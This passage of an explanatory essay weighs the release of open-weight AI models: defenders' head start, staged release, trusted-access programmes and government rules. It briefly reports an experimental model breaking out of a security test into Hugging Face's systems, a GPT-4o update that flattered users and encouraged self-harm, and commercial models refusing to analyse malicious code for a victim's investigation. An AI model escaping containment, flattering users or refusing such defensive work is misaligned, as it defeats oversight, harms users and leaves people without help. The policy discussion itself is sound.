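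Those who think a release adds little have other arguments. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the software flaws that the most advanced models find. Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica argues that restricting American developers won't keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. Hall quotes him in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* and reports that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

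Stoica's argument is strong against a ban in one country, but weaker against a delay. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A release that shortens the gap by three months gives defenders three months less, even if someone else would have published a similar model later. How much harm this does depends on how quickly organisations fix the flaws that defenders find.

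A mistaken release is also harder to correct than a mistaken delay, because a developer can end a delay at any time but can't recall published weights. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

### Benefits of open weights

Open-weight models have substantial benefits, including some for safety. AISI notes that organisations can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their own tasks, and rely on them without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw them. Its own researchers use them for work that requires access to weights. Much of the research on how refusals work and fail would have been impossible without such access.

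Open models can also help defenders when closed ones refuse. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but switched to a Chinese open-weight model after their safety restrictions led them to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. The restrictions could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attacker's work.

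Stoica also worries about letting a few companies control the most powerful systems. The economic benefits are plausible but poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues infer them mainly from studies of open-source software and open science, and acknowledge that direct evidence on open-weight models is limited.

### Managing release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model's weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and offer more restricted access otherwise. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. They also want better methods for tracing modified models back to their source.

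Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 was a short version of a staged release. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, the company also planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Such a programme can't restrict downloaded copies unless the company leaves those abilities out of the public weights. Two weeks is also very little time to fix whatever problems the tests reveal.

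Governments had few binding rules for open weights when Özcan and colleagues surveyed them in July 2025. The European Union's voluntary code of practice advised developers of open and closed general-purpose models to adopt core safety measures before release. It emphasised safeguards and documentation at that stage for open-weight models, because they are so difficult to monitor afterwards. The United States had voluntary guidelines. China's rules covered open models but focused on content, intellectual property and users' rights.

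A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that governments should put less effort into keeping dangerous models from bad actors, which it calls an unwinnable battle, and more into securing public and private computer systems. This is good advice for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. It works less well for biology, because people can't be patched against a new pathogen the way software can be patched against an attack. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the "High" level, and call for investment in protection against both biological threats and cyberattacks.
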